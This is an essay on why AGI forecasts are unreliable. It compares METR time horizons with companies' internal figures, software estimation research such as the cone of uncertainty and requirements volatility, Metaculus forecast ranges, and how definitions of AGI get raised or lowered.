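In November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. Because METR hadn't measured every model, Naam converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

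These ratios compare estimates for the same models. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of the internal horizon, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Critics have objected to the index, suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and pointed out that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The objection to the index has some force. The 26.7 hours appears to be a horizon at 80% success, while METR's best figure in November was about the same length at 50%. If the horizons at those two rates differ by the same ratio as they did for GPT-5, METR's figure corresponds to about five hours at 80%. That is roughly 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes,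 which is still a huge gap but much smaller than 133 times. Outsiders can't easily test whether Anthropic is far ahead, and Naam criticizes the company for publishing less than its rivals.

Even a small share of impossible tasks could greatly shorten an AI's 80% horizon. Suppose 10% of the requests that employees make are impossible to complete, perhaps because they are too vague. An AI would then have to complete 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, and with a curve like GPT-5's this would shorten its horizon by a factor of 2.3. If 19% were impossible, the factor would be about 40, as large as the whole gap. The true share may be much lower, but the 80% horizon depends heavily on it in any work where some requests are bound to fail.

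Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against treating METR's chart as a forecast of office work than against METR's own claims. A factor of 33 is one and a half orders of magnitude, which is within the range METR expected between different kinds of work. The table shows how much each choice would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon, if horizons double every 3.6 months on every measure.

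| Choice | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Taking account of failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Using slower or faster human testers | Up to 2.3 times longer or shorter | Up to 4 months earlier or later |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% (GPT-5) | 5.5 times shorter | 9 months later |
| Using OpenAI's internal work instead of benchmarks | 33 times shorter | 18 months later |
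| Using Google's internal work instead of benchmarks | 41 times shorter | 19 months later |

If Naam is right that internal horizons are growing more slowly, the delays in the last two rows are too short and will increase.

### The case for keeping one threshold

Defenders of a single milestone reply that people eventually have to act, and that a law, a contract or an emergency plan needs a point at which something changes. Legislators know that nobody matures overnight, but they still set a voting age. A trend line for AI doesn't show where to set such a point. If METR's trend continues from 27 hours, AI will succeed half the time at tasks as long as a working month (about 167 hours) by September 2027, and at tasks as long as a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028. A government that wants to impose a rule before AI becomes too powerful must still decide which of these task lengths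 matters, if either does.

Regulators sometimes avoid the question by choosing a threshold for inputs, such as the computing power a company uses to train a system. Sarma and colleagues accept this only as a supplement. Inputs can be easier to observe than abilities, but the same computing power can produce systems of very different ability, and companies can stay just below the limit.

They also defend the idea of AGI against critics who say AI's abilities are too uneven for any threshold to make sense. If AGI means doing every task as well as a human expert, the definition is coherent however uneven AI's abilities are, and AI hasn't met it yet. But unevenness makes progress harder to measure. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

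But people who need a threshold don't all need the same one. Leading AI companies already have safety policies that require extra precautions when a system shows particular dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone would call it AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft went further when they replaced the AGI condition in a payment term with a calendar date. Governments that follow these examples will have to define several thresholds instead of one, but each should be easier to settle because its writers will know which decision it is for.

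## Does uncertainty shrink as the work proceeds?

By McConnell's argument, forecast dates for an AI milestone will become more reliable as it gets closer only if somebody also decides what the milestone requires. Researchers can check whether estimates for software projects improved with time, because companies have finished many of these projects and revised their estimates along the way.

### How an opinion became data

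When Boehm published the cone of uncertainty in 1981, he explained in a footnote that he had set its ranges "subjectively". He meant them as 80% confidence limits, so an initial estimate should be within a factor of four of the actual cost 80% of the time. McConnell, however, describes the cone as a summary of measurements, plotting the error "found in estimates created by skilled estimators".

Laurent Bossavit, who has taught software engineers about project planning, used the cone before he noticed the footnote. In his chapter for Leanpub, he recalls that he started to draw the diagram for a class but stopped because he realized he didn't understand it. He had assumed that Boehm had compared many estimates with actual results and drawn the cone around the outermost points.

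Bossavit then traced how other people had come to believe the same thing. In 1990, the researcher Luiz Laranjeira wrote that Boehm's result was "empirically validated", citing the section of the book that contains the footnote. Laranjeira treated the edge of the cone as an exponential curve and calculated how much design work a team must do to reach a given accuracy. McConnell's 1996 book, which made the cone popular, cited Laranjeira's research as suggesting that accuracy depends on how well a team has defined its software, but Laranjeira had assumed this rather than discovered it.

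Boehm's experience still gives his opinion some weight, but the cone is oddly symmetrical, so a one-year project seems as likely to get an early estimate of four years as one of three months. Bossavit objects that software projects are late much more often than early, and that many stay "90% done" for a very long time. His extreme example is the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*, which was supposedly a year from delivery for 15 years in a row.

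Boehm's colleagues later applied data from US Air Force projects and other sources to the cone. Morendil notes in *The citations game* that Wikipedia lists this work as one of two empirical validations. The best-known test did not support the cone.

### What happened at Landmark Graphics

Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) describes the only public data on how software schedules change during a project. The data come from Landmark Graphics, a Houston software company, and cover 121 completed projects and 882 estimates, about seven per project. Managers reported every week and revised an estimate whenever the core team agreed on a new one.

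In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Todd Little (2006) analyzes projects at Landmark, where he worked. He reports that the errors followed a lognormal distribution and that the range of uncertainty was nearly identical throughout the project. Errors in a lognormal distribution multiply instead of adding, so if the typical project takes as long as its estimate, taking twice as long is as likely as taking half as long. For a 12-month estimate, finishing 12 months late is as likely as finishing six months early. This fits Bossavit's complaint about late projects better than a symmetrical range of dates would.

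A constant range seems impossible, because by the last day everybody knows how long the project took. Shape of Code explains that estimates of the total have to improve because no sensible manager estimates a total shorter than the time already spent. If *A* is the actual total, *E* is the estimate and *p* is the fraction of the work completed, then *E* must be at least *pA*, so *A*/*E* can be no more than 1/*p*. This limit tightens as the work proceeds, even if the managers learn nothing. A half-finished project can take at most twice its current estimate, and one 80% finished can take at most 1.25 times its estimate.

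The range can therefore stay constant only for estimates of the time remaining. Suppose a project will take 12 months, and its managers' estimates of the remaining time are always off by up to a factor of two in either direction.

| Months worked | Months really left | Estimates of months left | Estimates of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 to 12 | 9 to 18 |
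| 9 | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | 10.5 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 11.5 to 13 |

The last column forms a cone. Its upper edge falls from 2 times the true total to 1.5 and then 1.25 times, as McConnell's does, even though the managers get no better at estimating the remaining work.

McConnell's cone, however, narrows sooner. It narrows to a factor of 1.25 about 30% of the way through the schedule, when the managers in this example could still overestimate the total by a factor of 1.7. So McConnell is claiming that good teams really do learn something early on, but Little found no sign of that at Landmark.

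McConnell answered that the cone shows the best case. In an interview with Software Engineering Radio, he described it as what can happen on a healthy project, where the team tackles the largest sources of uncertainty first so that only smaller ones remain. Many teams leave the hardest problems until the end, and outside events keep disrupting their plans. When McConnell gives a class of about 20 people three minutes to list routine events that invalidate estimates, they typically name 30 or 40, such as a key colleague leaving or a competitor releasing a feature they have to match.

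This reply is plausible, but it makes the cone very hard to refute, because a narrowing range counts as support for the cone and any other result can be blamed on bad management. To test the cone, researchers would have to identify the well-run projects before seeing how their estimates turned out. Bossavit concludes that the cone has no predictive power and serves mainly to win arguments with naive managers.

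Landmark's data are limited because they come from one company and exclude canceled projects, which probably had some of the worst estimates. Managers who overestimated a job had a reason to keep the spare time, which would make their estimates look accurate. Shape of Code adds that the data don't include how anyone arrived at the later estimates. A manager might have considered everything the team had learned, or just added a percentage that the people paying for the project would accept.

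### Estimates with a hidden bias

Landmark's data at least come from one company with one way of estimating. Figures combined from many companies may mix different ways of estimating. The Standish Group's widely quoted Chaos report claimed in 1994 that only 16% of software projects succeeded, and Little begins with a later Standish figure of 20% finishing on time. Standish judged projects by whether they met their original estimates of cost, time and functions.

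*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects, which cost hundreds of millions of euros in total. The results didn't match what had happened in the organizations. Standish's measure penalizes only underestimates, so a project that costs half its estimate counts as a success even though the estimate was far off, and a manager can get a good score by inflating every estimate.

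Eveleens and Verhoef also object to averaging numbers whose bias nobody knows. One company might always give the earliest possible finishing date and overrun by 50%, while another adds a large margin and finishes in two-thirds of the estimated time. Each is perfectly predictable to someone who knows its habits, but their combined estimates look very uncertain, with errors in both directions. The spread of a mixed set of forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how much any one forecaster knows.

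By 2010, Boehm's own group treated the narrowing of the cone as something teams had to work for. *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010) observes that teams do little to recalibrate their estimates after making them. The group built a system that measures the code written so far and uses the COCOMO II cost model to recalculate the effort required.

Forecasters of AGI can't easily copy this method. A team building a payroll program can compare the code it has written with the functions it still has to write, but nobody knows what fraction of the work on AGI is complete. Forecasters therefore can't calculate the limit of 1/*p* that improves late estimates of software projects.

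### Whether people learn from their mistakes

Estimators might also improve over time as they see how wrong they have been. Earlier research found that when software project leaders were 90% sure a range would contain the actual effort, it did so only 60% to 70% of the time. In principle, someone who misses that often should learn to give wider ranges or claim less confidence.

Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates* (2007), tested this under conditions that made learning as easy as possible. They paid ten professional programmers to complete five tasks on an existing web system. Before each task, the programmers studied the specification, typically for about an hour, and estimated the most likely effort. They then gave the probabilities that the actual effort would fall within 10% of the estimate, between 60% and 150% of it, and between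 50% and 200% of it. They received feedback as soon as they finished each task, before starting the next.

| Range around the estimate | Average confidence, tasks 1 to 3 | Actually in range | Average confidence, tasks 4 and 5 | Actually in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 110% | 56% | 7% | 62% | 35% |
| 60% to 150% | 80% | 50% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% to 200% | 94% | 60% | 91% | 80% |

The gap between the programmers' confidence and their results narrowed because their average error fell from 74% to 28% as they got to know the system, while their confidence hardly changed. Gruschke and Jørgensen suggest that the programmers may have accepted that they had been overconfident before but believed they had now learned better.

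A similar study of five students separated the two kinds of learning by using unrelated tasks, so that finishing one didn't make the next easier to estimate. On the first five tasks, the students were 50% confident that their estimates would be within 10% of the actual value, and they were right 16% of the time. On the last five, they were 43% confident and right 8% of the time. Three of the students got somewhat better at judging their own accuracy. They had deliberately compared their confidence with earlier results, while the other two mostly relied on intuition.

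In interviews, the students said they usually counted a task as a success if it ended five minutes outside the range, and often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions irrelevant to future tasks. Only one of the professionals, who said he had become "more humble", clearly reduced his confidence during the study.

The range from 60% to 150% is close to the width that McConnell gives the cone for a project with complete requirements, and Boehm intended such ranges to contain the truth 80% of the time. The programmers also expected about 80%, but the range contained the truth for only 58% of their 50 estimates, even though they worked from written specifications. The comparison is rough because the tasks were small, and errors on small tasks partly cancel out in a large project, but it suggests that Boehm may have been overconfident too.

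Gruschke and Jørgensen mention a distinction between "kind" learning environments, which give accurate feedback that improves later judgments, and "wicked" ones, which don't. Forecasting AGI is about as wicked as possible. The programmers received five results in about a week, whereas none of the three Metaculus questions on AGI and superintelligence has produced a result.

### The same test on Metaculus

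If Little's result applies to AI milestones, the crowd's ranges may shrink when measured in months but not as a fraction of the time remaining. The superintelligence question is convenient for checking this because it asks about the interval between two events that haven't happened yet, so the range can't shrink just because part of the interval has passed.

In November 2024, the crowd's median for casens's question was 42.2 months, with an interquartile range of 12.1 to 141.6. By the second half of 2026, the median had fallen by a third to 28.1 months, with an interquartile range of 8.45 to 117. The ratio of the upper quartile to the lower one rose from 11.7 to 13.8 over the same period.

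The range narrowed by about 16% in months but widened slightly relative to the length of the interval. On a logarithmic scale, which suits errors that multiply, it grew by only about 7%, too little to count as a real change. Almost two years of rapid progress in AI made the crowd expect superintelligence to follow weak AGI sooner, but didn't make the crowd more certain about the length of the interval.

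The weak AGI question asks for a date, so the time remaining does decrease. In late October 2025, the page for the casens question also listed a range for weak AGI, from 9 April 2026 to May 2031. The table compares that range with the range from the second half of 2026, which was 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

| Weak AGI question | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the interquartile range | 61 months | 37 months |
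| Time until the median date | 23 months | 14 months from July, or 11 from October |
| Width divided by time remaining | 2.7 | 2.7 from July, or 3.4 from October |

The range narrowed by two years, but the time remaining until the median date shrank by at least as large a proportion. Relative to that time, the crowd was no more certain than it had been a year earlier, and perhaps less.

Apart from the temporary move to June 2028, the median has been surprisingly steady. It was 2 October 2027 in November 2024, 27 September 2027 in October 2025 and 3 September 2027 in the second half of 2026. A reader might conclude that the crowd had found the right date.

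In October 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 April 2026, and no qualifying system had arrived by that day. With no other news, the crowd should then have moved its median to the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast, which falls between September 2027 and May 2031, probably around 2029. The median stayed in September 2027, so the crowd must have become more optimistic by a year or more, which offset the expected delay.

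These comparisons are only suggestive, because Little compared estimates with what happened, whereas a range on Metaculus shows how uncertain the crowd thinks it is. The programmers Gruschke and Jørgensen studied show how much perceived uncertainty can differ from actual error. If the crowd was overconfident in 2025, for example, its relative range should have grown as it noticed the mistake, and that would be an improvement.

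There are also very few snapshots. The weak AGI median moved by nine months and back within 2026, so a range recorded in a different month could give a different ratio. The superintelligence question had 283 forecasters in November 2024 and 357 in 2026, and the newcomers may have increased the disagreement. An aggregate range also combines each forecaster's uncertainty with the disagreement between forecasters, so it could stay wide even if each forecaster became more certain, as long as they favored different dates.

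### Clear targets that forecasters missed

Many forecasts of well-defined targets have been poor, which suggests that an unclear definition is not the only thing keeping these ranges wide. Todd's October 2026 review compared forecasts from several groups with the results, and most of the questions left little room for argument about what counted.

| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
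| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, so most of them missed by even more. On FrontierMath, Todd expected AI to score 97% in 2030, but it had almost reached that score by September 2026. AI took 13 months from August 2025, when Todd joined the forecasting panel, to make progress that Todd had expected to take at least 52. The forecast was therefore off by a factor of about four, as much as Boehm's cone allows at the initial concept stage, even though the target was clear.

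The largest miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for a problem of this kind, a wait roughly 17 times as long as the actual one seems to have been. One early solution doesn't prove that their whole distribution was wrong. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

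Forecasts made close to the event weren't much better either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The earlier median of 2054 implies a chance of a little over 2% a year, if the chance is the same every year. After another year and a half of progress, and perhaps three months before OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution, forecasters were only about twice as optimistic.

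Alexander finds this puzzling because AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about the world, yet both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and a run of misses may have a single cause. If AI in general improved faster than expected, forecasts of its programming scores, mathematics scores and revenue would all be too low. The misses in the table are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes.

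Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and the heads of AI companies have tended to be slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI had progressed more slowly overall than their scenario predicted. Even when the target is clear, forecasts can be wrong in either direction, and by a lot.

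Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too low. Todd doubted that the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and so chose figures about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly once it starts to move. Neither mistake had to do with what the questions meant. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, after seeing the scores, and forecast more accurately from then on.

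## How far do targets move, and in which direction?

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was badly wrong, but its target stayed the same. Software teams seldom have a fixed target, because clients keep changing what they want during the project. Researchers have measured these changes, and their figures give some idea of how far a loosely defined target might move between a forecast and its outcome.

### Volatility, growth and churn

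Requirements volatility is the share of a project's requirements that people add, delete or change in a given period:

volatility = (added + deleted + changed) / total number of requirements

The formula combines two problems that *Characterizing the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Systems Engineering Effort* (Peña and Valerdi, 2010) treats separately. Creep is growth in scope, while churn is instability, in which people keep rewriting requirements without necessarily adding any. In a project with 100 requirements, either adding 20 or rewriting 20 counts as 20% volatility, but only adding them makes the product bigger.

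*Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) follows one release of a business program with roughly eight million lines of code and about 120 developers. Over 16 months, staff submitted 78 formal change requests, 42 of which concerned requirements. Requirements volatility was 6.9% in April 2002 and peaked at 16.85% in May, when reviewers were finishing with the specification. It rose slightly again in July, as the design phase ended, and reached zero by November.

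Nurmuliani and colleagues give an overall change rate of 6% and call it tolerable. This appears to be a monthly average, because the monthly figures add up to about 41%. In total, staff made roughly two changes for every five requirements, and may have changed some requirements more than once.

Most of the changes expanded the target. Of the 37 requests that made only one kind of change, 21 added requirements, eight deleted them and eight modified them, mostly to clarify the wording. The most common reason for adding a requirement was to improve the design, usually because developers had learned more about the product. Most other additions came from customers' changing demands or the company's own plans.

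Peña and Valerdi asked specialists from organizations such as Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy what share of a large engineering project's requirements they would expect to change. Most expected more than 20% to change in the concept phase and less than 5% once the system was entering service. In a separate exercise, nine participants estimated that the cost penalty for a change rose from 1.25 in the concept phase to 20 at the end. By these estimates, changing 5% of the requirements at the end costs four times as much as changing 20% at the start. The figures are expert opinions, not measurements, but they agree with most of the literature that late changes do more harm.

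Four of the nine participants thought that changes in the concept phase shouldn't count as volatility. By that standard, many people who argue about AGI aren't moving a target, because they have never agreed on one. A follow-up article, *Characterizing the impact of requirements volatility on systems engineering effort* (2015), drew on five workshops where experts ranked poor initial understanding of the system and of customers' needs as the leading cause of volatility.

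Engineers don't agree on how much change in requirements a project can tolerate. NASA's *Software Requirements Volatility* sets limits of 40% at the critical design review, 20% when the team integrates the software and 10% when the software is ready to test. It doesn't specify the period these percentages cover and cites no evidence for them, so they are best treated as rules of thumb. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) cites reports that projects ran late or over budget once changes exceeded 0.5% to 1% a month. In its case study, changes to the release exceeded 1% in six of the eight months measured.

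Davis and colleagues also report that between 20% and 53% of a typical project's original requirements change before it ends. The 53% figure comes from the Standish Group, whose success rates Eveleens and Verhoef found misleading, so the 20% figure may be safer to use.

Requirements growth compounds, so it harms a long project more than its monthly rate suggests. *Quantifying requirements volatility effects* (Kulk and Verhoef, 2008) therefore expresses it as a compound monthly rate, like interest on a loan. At 2% a month, a product roughly doubles in size in 36 months (1.02^36 ≈ 2.04).

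When a product grows during development, the time needed to finish it can much more than double. Suppose a team works at a constant pace and could have built the original product in 18 months. If the product grows by 2% a month, the team needs about 39 months. If the original product would have taken 19 months, the team never finishes, because the product starts growing faster than the team can build it before the team catches up. Real teams avoid this by hiring people or refusing requests.

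### Chasing a target that recedes

The arithmetic is simpler if the target moves at a steady speed. Let *D* be the distance to the target, *v* the progress made each year and *r* the distance the target recedes each year. The gap closes by *v* − *r* a year, so arrival takes *D*/(*v* − *r*) years. The table shows arrival times for *D* = 10 and *v* = 2.

| Distance the target recedes each year | Years until arrival |
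|---|---|
| −1 (it comes closer) | 3.3 |
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20 |
| 2 or more | Never |

A forecaster who knows exactly how far away the target is and how fast AI is improving can therefore still be wrong by any number of years. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out either. If the target is equally likely to approach or recede by 1 a year, the average wait is 6.7 years, even though the target's average movement is zero.

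The model assumes constant speeds, but AI progress has been speeding up. On METR's recent trend, quadrupling the required task length would delay the milestone by only about seven months. A given shift in the target causes less delay when progress is fast, which is one reason to worry less about definitions than the table suggests.

But people may raise the bar because AI has improved. Suppose *r* is a fixed fraction *k* of *v*, so that faster progress also makes the target recede faster. AI then takes *D*/((1 − *k*)*v*) years to reach the target. If people raise the bar half as far as AI advances, the wait is twice as long as for a fixed target, however fast AI improves. If they raise it as far as AI advances, AI never reaches the target.

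A single distance also oversimplifies what people mean by AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes two scales that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023: generality, which is how many tasks a system can do, and capability, which is how well it does each one. The chess computer Deep Blue had high capability but little generality, while the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps the reverse. Both scales are continuous, so neither has an obvious point at which to set the bar. If someone demands more generality but less capability than before, it is unclear whether the bar has gone up or down.

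Outsiders also can't easily tell from a changing forecast whether the target has moved. The median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI moved more than nine months earlier between June and July 2026. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI or begun to expect a more lenient reading of the tests, and either would change the median in the same way.

### The requirement and the need behind it

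Measures of volatility count changes to a document, but a document can stay the same while the reason for writing it changes. Davis and colleagues therefore distinguish between a requirement, which is a documented, observable feature of the desired system, and a need, which is what the customers or the market really need. Needs change whether or not anyone notices, and people's perceptions of their needs change when they try a prototype or an early version, but the document changes only when somebody edits it.

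Researchers have often found that projects with more edits to their requirements cost more, take longer and have more defects. Davis and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify forbidding edits, because managers should consider the cost of satisfying the customer, not just the cost of development. A manager could make development very cheap by asking for almost nothing, but the cost of satisfying the customer also depends on the gap between the requirements and the customer's needs. If the needs change and the requirements don't, the team may finish on time and within budget but deliver something the customer can't use.

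The argument doesn't justify every edit. Requirements should change about as fast as needs do, so if a manager rewrites them to gratify someone's ego when the needs haven't changed, the project suffers for nothing. The argument is conceptual and its graphs have no scales, so a manager can't use it to work out how many edits a project needs. Still, it undermines the idea that a team can eliminate the risk of a moving target by refusing to edit the specification.

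Forecasting platforms have a better reason than software managers to refuse edits. A client who wants an extra feature can pay for it, but a platform that rewrites a question has no similar way to compensate people who have already answered. Scores are also hard to compare if forecasters answered different versions. So a platform usually keeps the question fixed, even as what people need to know changes.

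The weak AGI question was meant to show when AI would become broadly capable, and its tests were a reasonable guide to that while no system could pass most of them. The date now depends largely on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so the tests no longer serve that purpose, partly because AI can already do much of what people wanted to be warned about.

Unlucky wording can make a requirement stop serving its purpose even sooner. The Metaculus question on the Loebner silver medal opened in September 2021, although the organizers had held their last contest in 2019, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*. Five people still forecast when the medal would be awarded, with a median of July 2031. Nobody was going to award it, though the forecasters may have had sensible views about when a chatbot could fool a panel of judges.

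### How the weak AGI question has changed

The wording of the weak AGI question has changed somewhat, judging by forum users' quotations of its rules at different times. An older version defines "an artificial general intelligence" as a single system that passes the four tests. A version that people quoted after GPT-4 came out applies the same tests to an "AI system", so it no longer implies that passing them amounts to AGI. This edit made the wording more accurate without making the question easier or harder.

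The rule about the SAT seems to have changed in substance. In older quotations, the rule allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, although a developer may use other mathematics problems freely. In 2024, a forum user still cited this limit as a reason to think the crowd's date was too early. A quotation that appears to be later omits the limit and ends with the requirement that the system work from images of the exam pages. Metaculus therefore probably dropped the limit in 2024 or later, though the person quoting the rule may have shortened it.

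The quotations include no reason for the change, but there is an obvious practical one. A trader on Manifold was sure that all current language models had SAT questions in their training data and doubted that anyone would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus.

The edit was good given the limit's purpose, which was presumably to stop a system from passing by memorizing the exam. There is little reason to suspect memorization in models that can prove new theorems. But for a forecaster who had chosen a late date because of the limit, the edit would have moved the target closer without any progress in AI.

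Metaculus' administrators moved the Turing test in the other direction. The question asks for a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal, which could be read to include a chat with an uninformed judge. The administrators looked at transcripts of past contests and found that judges had asked the programs Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that also appear in the question. They therefore decided that the test must be adversarial and the judges reasonably well informed. They didn't need to edit the rule, but the test was now harder than anyone who had read it more leniently would have expected.

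If both edits count, two of the four tests have changed since the question opened, a volatility of 50%. All of it is churn, since there are still four tests. One edit made the question easier and the other made it harder, so they don't show a steady drift in either direction.

### Who raises the bar

The Turing test is the most familiar case of people demanding more of AI after it met an earlier standard. Alan Turing's own 1950 version was lenient. He predicted that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. GPT-4.5 beat that comfortably in 2025, when judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

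In an online discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a commenter learned what Turing had proposed and conceded that AI had passed. The commenter still thought a stricter version on Metaculus was useful for deciding when AGI had been achieved, but that Turing's probably wasn't. The stricter version wasn't a response to GPT-4.5, although this looks like moving the goalposts. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* opened in July 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Under its rules, the human participants also try to make the machine fail, and at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of those participants.

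The commenter had therefore moved to a harder test that already existed. The move still affects the milestone's estimated date, because forecasters have estimated that an AI will pass the stricter test in May 2029, about four years after GPT-4.5 passed the short one.

Puzzle makers have raised the bar more deliberately. OpenAI's o3 model did well on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024 but scored only 3% on the next set, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The discussion of that result cites François Chollet, who created the puzzles and argues that AI companies train their models to avoid a type of mistake once it becomes widely known, but a slightly different prompt can still produce it. If so, a published test gets easier even when AI hasn't become any more general, and a new test only restores the original standard.

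This defense was convincing when o3 scored 3%, but it is less so now that GPT-6 Astra has almost perfect results on the third set of puzzles, which tests how well a system handles games it has never seen. A critic may still have good reasons to want a fourth set. But someone who rejects every test as soon as AI passes it is raising the bar as fast as AI advances, and in the model above, AGI never arrives by that person's standard.

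Some traders expect this to happen. In the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, the creator expected a system to deserve the label but bet against it because the market required industry experts to agree, and the creator doubted they would. Another trader worried that these experts would exaggerate, and compared asking them to asking a car salesman about a car. In the market on whether the strong AGI question is too weak, the creator feared that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still pass the tests.

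### Who lowers it

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks companies lower the bar for AGI. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He says businesses that talk of reaching AGI within a few quarters usually mean something much easier. He has met high-school students who avoid whole subjects because they expect AGI to make those subjects pointless, and chief executives who plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in time. But Ng also moves a target in the other direction, since he finds the original Turing test insufficient and proposes a harder one.

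OpenAI's definitions of AGI have changed a lot, but they haven't simply become easier to meet. Its charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay from February 2025, describes a definition OpenAI reportedly agreed with Microsoft, which is an AI system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A profitable system might not be general, and, as the essay points out, a general one might be too expensive to run at a profit.

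The essay also said it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI announced AGI to market its technology. At the time, prices implied a 27% chance of an announcement in 2025 on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. None came that year, and even in September 2026 Brockman stopped short of formally declaring AGI. There is good evidence that executives use the term loosely, but much less evidence that companies have officially adopted an easier standard and claimed to meet it.

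People with no AI products to sell have also lowered the standard for AGI. In January 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan announced that AGI had already arrived, at some unknown moment (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan's argument is based on the word "general". Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, each had one purpose, whereas language models turned out to do far more than their makers had trained them for. Sloan's standard is a natural reading of the word, and it is lower than Ng's because it requires generality but very little capability.

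The same month, Planned Obsolescence discussed a claim by the policy writer Dean Ball that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra disagreed because the model still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. The charter's text hadn't changed, but Ball and Cotra applied it differently. Cotra wrote that the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down", and she tries to avoid it.

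Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with the robots, factories and power plants they would need to keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. This is a far higher bar than AGI as most people understand it, but Cotra gives it a different name, so readers are unlikely to confuse forecasts of the two.

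These cases are examples, not a systematic count, so they can't establish whether the bar for AGI is rising or falling on average. The better-documented cases of raising the bar resemble what Nurmuliani and colleagues saw in software, where developers added requirements after learning more about the product. People used to assume that a machine able to hold a conversation could also do most office work. When language models could converse but couldn't do most office work, it was reasonable to ask for more. The cases of lowering the bar are mostly nonbinding public statements.

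Toner observes in *The term AGI is almost useless* that many people expect to know AGI when they see it, and that this plainly isn't working. The moving-target model shows how far apart their arrival dates could be. Suppose everyone starts with a target five years away, but each year some people move it closer by half a year's progress and others push it back by the same amount. The first group will see it arrive after about three years and the second after ten, even if they agree about everything AI can do.

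## Do forecasters answer the written criteria or the headline word?

Written criteria can stop people from forecasting different milestones under the same name, but only if forecasters read them. Someone who sees a question about the first "general AI system" may just enter a date for their own idea of AGI, in which case the criteria make little difference. The most informative evidence comes from surveys that asked about almost the same event in two ways and got very different dates.

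### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at either of two leading conferences took part. In 2023, the team wrote to authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, or 15% of those contacted.

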